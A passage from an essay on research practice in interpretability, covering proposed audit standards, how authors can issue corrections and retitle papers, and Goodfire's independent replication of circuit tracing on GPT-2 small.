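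A common objection to such standards is that a study may look rigorous just because it has passed a checklist. Lan and colleagues accept this risk. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements and be one consideration among many, and they say nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested it in practice.

In their own imaginary audit, a study claims to have found the components a medical model uses to recognise a possible heart attack. The auditors reproduce its main plots and find that the prompts, baselines and patching are sound. But the study measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several important components have almost no effect, or a negative one. Auditors whose checklist didn't mention the metric would have approved the study.

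The platform also needs people to do the checking, but researchers currently get little credit for correcting one plot in someone else's paper. Lan and colleagues therefore suggest public profiles that list a person's reviews and replications. They say they have no active users yet. Second Look Research, a smaller project, aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work, and can do so without a whole community taking part.

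### Corrections and replications

Authors can correct their own work without waiting for such a platform. The simplest way is to add a dated note saying which claim has changed and why, and to keep the original text available. The SoLU team added a similar note about its neuron ratings. A note on the group-operations paper might read: "October 2024: Wu and colleagues found structure in these networks that we missed. We no longer think our algorithm fully describes what the networks learn."

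A correction to the headline claim belongs at the top of the write-up, since few people will reach a note at the end. Authors can also change a misleading title. Lan and colleagues cite the SAE study by Heap and colleagues as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but its current title is about automated metrics failing to distinguish trained from random transformers. The current title makes it clearer that the problem lies with the metrics. Preprint servers keep earlier versions, so readers can see what changed, but authors should still explain the change in a sentence.

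When someone else criticizes an article, the authors can publish the criticism with it, as Distill did with the commentary it invited for its Circuits thread, or at least link to it. Readers can then see the disagreement without searching for it, even if the authors haven't changed their minds. A correction published only as a separate paper reaches people who follow the field closely, and they are the least likely to need it.

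An independent replication gives authors another reason to update the write-up. Re-running the original code can reveal missing files and numbers that don't match the text, but it will repeat any bug in the code. Writing new code from the published description can expose such a bug and tests whether the description is complete. Nanda considers both rigorous replications of shaky results and good failed replications of popular papers very valuable.

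Goodfire took the second approach with circuit tracing. Its researchers trained their own replacement layers for GPT-2 small, with 589,824 features, and wrote their own code for building attribution graphs. They tested the method on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had worked out part of how the model does this and found neurons that favour years later than the starting year.

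Goodfire also found features that favour larger numbers. But one of the most influential favours numbers above about 60 whatever the starting year is, so it would support 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another favours small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires. An unexpected feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, and is active in phrases like "pros and cons".

The researchers conclude that circuit tracing can find relevant, interpretable features, but that the overall results are less clean than in the earlier work, and they don't know why. They selected features using only the 1711 prompt, rather than combining results from many prompts as the earlier researchers had, and then chose by hand which ones to show. A citation of this replication should therefore say that it confirmed that the method can find relevant features, but recovered the known mechanism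 only in part.
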